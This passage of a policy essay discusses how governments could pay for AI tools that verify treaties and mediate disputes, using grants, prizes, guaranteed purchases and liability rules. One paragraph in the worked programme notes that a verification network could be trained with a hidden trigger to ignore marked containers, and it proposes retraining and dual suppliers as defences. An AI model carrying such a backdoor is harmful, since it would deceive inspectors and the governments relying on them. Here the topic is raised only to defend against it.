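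Nuclear inspectors could try the same kind of open competition. They could ask for anything that would help them track spent fuel, rather than specifying a program for spotting casks, and a company that makes security cameras for warehouses might apply. But a company that wins an Air Force award can hope for a much larger contract afterwards, while the IAEA has only €2.8 million in 2026 for developing new instruments. Open competitions would also help less with devices used only for treaty verification, because no company would have a commercial version to adapt.

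Companies also care about the form of the contract. For the thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people who run AI companies. They considered the US Department of Defense an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. They preferred contracts that were quick to award, negotiable and flexible enough to let them revise the product as they worked. A treaty inspectorate can't be flexible about the rule it enforces, but it could let developers choose and revise the method of checking compliance.

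### Creating customers

A government can also create demand without funding any research. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three US policies intended to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines:

- In 1986, a compensation fund began to protect makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects.
- In 1991, health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine.
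- In 1993, Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in full.

The policies made new vaccines for six diseases more profitable. Finkelstein compared these diseases with others that the policies didn't affect. Companies started about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases, beginning about a year after each policy. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led companies to invest about 6 cents more per year in research.

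If that ratio held for verification tools, a rule that created a market of $50 million a year would attract about $3 million a year of research. Nobody knows whether it would, but the calculation suggests that creating customers is an expensive way to get research unless they need the product anyway.

Finkelstein found no effect on animal trials or patents, which come earlier in development. Acemoglu and Linn similarly found that drug approvals rose with market size but patents did not. New customers may therefore help most with tools that are nearly ready, such as programs for reviewing footage. Devices that confirm how an AI chip has been used still need basic engineering, so grants suit them better.

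More research isn't always beneficial. Finkelstein judged that the new vaccine trials for most of the six diseases were socially wasteful, because companies were mainly trying to take customers from one another. For one disease, however, the benefits of the new research exceeded those of vaccinating more people with the old vaccine.

More recent evidence from China suggests that a government can attract research even while it bargains prices down. The Chinese authorities offer insurance coverage for new drugs in return for large price cuts. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used vaccines, which the policy didn't affect, as a comparison and found that the policy added 0.56 clinical trials per disease per year. An inspectorate that can't pay high prices might similarly offer a large, predictable number of installations.

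### Guaranteed purchases

A developer with only one possible customer faces what economists call the *hold-up problem*. Suppose a company spends €10 million developing a verification tool that only an inspectorate would buy, and the tool then costs €1 million a year to run. Once the company has spent the €10 million, the inspectorate can offer €1.1 million a year, and the company will accept because it has no other buyer. If the company foresees this, it won't develop the tool. The customer can solve the problem by committing to a price before the company invests.

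The best-known test of this idea involved a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an *advance market commitment*. Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies that signed ten-year supply contracts could charge no more than $3.50 a dose, but would receive a subsidy on top for the first doses they sold. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much of the expected need of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

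Three companies eventually produced suitable vaccines. By 2020, more than 150 million children had been vaccinated, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But the vaccines might have arrived anyway, since some were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have appeared without it, or at what price.

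The vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, offers a rough comparison. The same international alliance bought it over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, which had a commitment. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This is evidence that the commitment sped up supply, though two vaccines can differ in many other ways. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarises outside reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on the estimates.

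Critics of the scheme thought $3.50 a dose was too much. GSK and Pfizer later continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is the worse mistake, because children die if companies refuse. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that companies would refuse the lower price, although that figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the money.

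The pneumococcal scheme mainly shows what a guarantee can do for a nearly finished product. A more distant target, such as a tamper-proof monitor for AI chips, might bring larger benefits, but Kremer and colleagues warn that distant targets have less political appeal. Companies lobby for a guarantee when they have a product close to market, and politicians may have left office before a distant project produces benefits.

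### Prizes and the AI Cyber Challenge

A prize can supply a measure of success as well as money, because the organisers must define exactly what counts as winning. In 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. The targets included volunteer-maintained code that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on.

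The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than companies often pay outside researchers for reporting a serious flaw.

DARPA awarded $29.5 million in all. It gave out $21 million of that before the final, which let small teams compete without depending on a win. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, and the seven teams that reached the final received $2 million each in 2024. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

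In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prize, because the general-purpose models inside the systems also improved that year. The contest was also for a skill with many private buyers, so it doesn't test whether a prize can produce a tool that has none. Attackers can also use systems that find flaws, and DARPA had the finalists release theirs for anyone to use.

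The method could also work for some coordination tools. Organisers can stage the removal of a fuel cask as easily as they can plant a flaw in a program. For mediation tools, they would first have to agree on what counts as a good settlement.

### What governments pay for now

Government budgets rarely list coordination tools separately, and the closest budget items also cover a lot of other work. In the United States, the nuclear security agency's non-proliferation research programme received more than $700 million a year from 2022 to 2024. That is several times the IAEA's entire verification budget, but much of the US money pays for sensors and satellites that detect nuclear explosions, not for AI.

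Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, has a £50 million programme called Scaling Trust that aims to let AI agents negotiate with one another and check one another's claims. Governments could use the results, but so could companies whose agents buy and sell things. The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, has funded AI tools for public deliberation, but on a much smaller scale.

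These programmes mostly fund research. A developer who succeeds must still find a government willing to buy the result and a rival government willing to trust it.

### A programme for one treaty tool

The instruments work better together, because each supplies something different. Suppose two rival countries keep sealed containers of nuclear material at 30 sites and have agreed not to move any without notice. They want a program that watches camera footage and reports only whether a container has left. The following programme is invented, and it would cost €30 million:

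| When | What the two governments pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | A mock storage site, staged footage and independent testing | €8 million |
| Year 1 | Prototype grants of €200,000 for each of ten teams | €2 million |
| End of year 2 | Prizes of €2.5 million for the two best teams that pass a first test | €5 million |
| Years 4 to 8 | Guaranteed purchases from two suppliers that pass the full test, at €100,000 per site per year in total | €15 million |

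**Who defines success.** A panel with equal numbers from both countries and a neutral chair sets the tests before any team applies. To pass the first test, a program must catch all of 60 staged removals. To pass the full test in year 3, it must catch all of 300, with no more than one false alarm per site per week. A program that misses 1 per cent of removals would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing the full test, but one that misses 0.1 per cent would still fail about a quarter of the time. The panel could allow a second attempt with new footage, but this would nearly double the weaker program's chance of passing.

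A laboratory in a neutral country runs the mock site, so nobody has to reveal footage of a real one. The laboratory publishes the training footage and keeps the test footage secret. Each country stages half of the removals in the test and tries to fool the program, for example by disguising a container or blocking a camera. Neither can complain that the test was too easy on the other.

Both governments pay half of the money into an account at the start, because a developer would have good reason to doubt a promise that the next government could cancel. If no team passes the first test, the governments will have spent €10 million and will own footage that other developers can use. The programme pays for results rather than giving large second-round grants, which did little in Howell's study.

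The number of teams matters as much as the size of the reward. If the same two teams win the prizes and the contracts, each receives €10 million. In a field of ten, a team with an average chance of winning can expect €2.2 million, including its €200,000 grant. If a serious attempt costs €5 million, no sensible company will enter. If four teams shared the same grant money, each could expect €5.5 million, so entering would be worthwhile.

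Both rival countries can inspect the program's code, but they need more than that to trust it, because somebody could train a neural network to ignore a container with a particular mark on it. They should also be able to retrain the program from the published footage and compare its behaviour with the supplier's version. Inspectors could buy a batch of identical computers, install some at random across the sites and let each country take others apart. Two programs from different suppliers would watch every site, so a cheat would have to fool both. If either program raises an alarm, human inspectors visit.

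Even with these precautions, each country would learn the program's weaknesses while inspecting it, so some unannounced visits would still be necessary. The programme also assumes that the two countries have already agreed on the rule.

A similar programme for mediation would need a narrower measure. Retired diplomats could privately assign points to each possible outcome of an invented dispute, then negotiate. The organisers would know which agreements were best for both sides, and could score an AI mediator on how much of the possible gain it helped the diplomats find. This would test whether the mediator can find good trades, but not whether a real government would tell it the truth or keep to the deal.

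### Objections

Acemoglu accepts that many government attempts to pick winning technologies have failed, and thinks companies and scientists are better placed to experiment. But he argues that officials can correct a distortion without predicting which invention will succeed. If they can measure the markups and the effects on outsiders, they can subsidise a whole field and leave the choice of method to others. This argument is weaker for coordination tools than for clean energy, because nobody has a good estimate of what a more reliable treaty is worth. Officials would still have to choose which problems to pay for, and companies would lobby them to describe those problems in ways that suited their own products.

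Public money can also replace private money instead of adding to it. National Academies slides on research subsidies cite Wallsten (2000), which compared 367 winners of US small-business grants with 90 unsuccessful applicants and found that the grants displaced the companies' own research spending. Later studies that focused on the funding cut-off are more encouraging. Howell found no displacement on average from the first energy grants, although she found signs of it among larger companies that won many awards. Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH money raised the total number of patents in a field, which wouldn't have happened if companies had cut their own research by the same amount.

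Tax breaks for private investors have a worse record. Howell and colleagues found that the tax breaks increased investments in young companies by about 18 per cent but didn't seem to create more high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the deals, often between a founder and relatives or insiders, would have happened anyway. Among coordination tools, subsidizing work that would have happened anyway is a much greater worry for business negotiation than for treaty verification.

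A tool can also work well and still go unused. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, support AI that public bodies fund and run, but warn that it must compete with private alternatives or risk irrelevance. Few people had reason to use the EU's website for consumer disputes, for example. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for use instead of delivery, as the worked programme does by paying for each site. They can also ask users to contribute, as in the vaccine scheme, where countries paid part of the price. Kremer and colleagues say such payments can prevent donors from wasting money on a product that meets its specification but that nobody wants.

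The hardest objection to answer is that governments fund AI for national advantage. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, a government investor, has taken a stake in Isomorphic Labs. The fund can defend this as a way to keep an important company in Britain and share in its profits. But Isomorphic was not short of private investors, and its drug-design engine is close to capabilities that could cause harm. In this case, public money has followed private demand instead of funding something private investors had neglected. The stake might give the government some influence over who can use the engine, but it wouldn't give other countries any special reason to trust it.

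The Air Force's open competitions raise the same problem, because a funding method that is good at producing new technology will produce weapons if the funder wants them. One of the competitions' best-known successes is Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. It won its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million of military contracts by the end of 2023.

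Verification can also serve the national interest, since a government that can't check what its rival is doing has to prepare for the worst. The United States paid for much of the seismology that later made a full test ban easier to accept, partly because it wanted to detect Soviet tests. But a tool that one country builds to watch another is unlikely to satisfy both, so in the worked programme the two rivals share the cost and control.

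### Changing what customers want

A government can also change market rules to influence which AI systems companies build. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out this approach. It divides the AI market into businesses, consumers, governments and AI companies' own internal use. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious customers than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. It also worries about internal use, because outsiders can see so little of it.

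CNAS recommends several changes:

- AI companies should publish more about their systems, so that customers and investors can reward safer ones.
- They should have to tell the government about certain severe risks, especially from models they use internally.
- Congress should settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm, and policymakers should encourage a market for AI insurance.
- Government agencies should use their own purchases to favour safe and secure products.

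Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose an AI tool has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. A company that would have to pay for all the damage should be willing to spend up to $5 million a year to remove the risk. If victims could recover only a fifth of their losses, the company would spend no more than $1 million a year. The damage from a large enough disaster could exceed everything the company owns, and liability alone would then be too weak. An insurer could cover more of the loss and would have its own reasons to check the company's safeguards.

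In Acemoglu's model, such rules reduce the harm term for commercial tools, whereas grants and guaranteed purchases make up for the benefits of coordination tools that their developers don't collect. The rules cost taxpayers less and apply to the whole market, not just to projects officials choose. But they need legislation, and badly designed liability could discourage protective products too. One policy in Finkelstein's study increased vaccine research by reducing manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits.

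Liability would not give anyone a reason to buy an AI system that verifies treaty compliance. No court can award damages for a war that better verification would have prevented, and foreign governments are hard to sue. CNAS is also concerned with American security, which it takes to include staying ahead of China in AI, so it doesn't set out to help the two countries reach agreements.

Disclosure and insurance could still help indirectly. If insurers wanted proof of how an AI company had trained and tested its models, they would pay for tools to check the company's claims, and treaty inspectors could adapt those tools. If American and Chinese law both required companies to keep records of their largest training runs, inspectors could also compare those records with the evidence from the chips. Each government would then need a way to check whether the other's companies had left anything out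 of their records.
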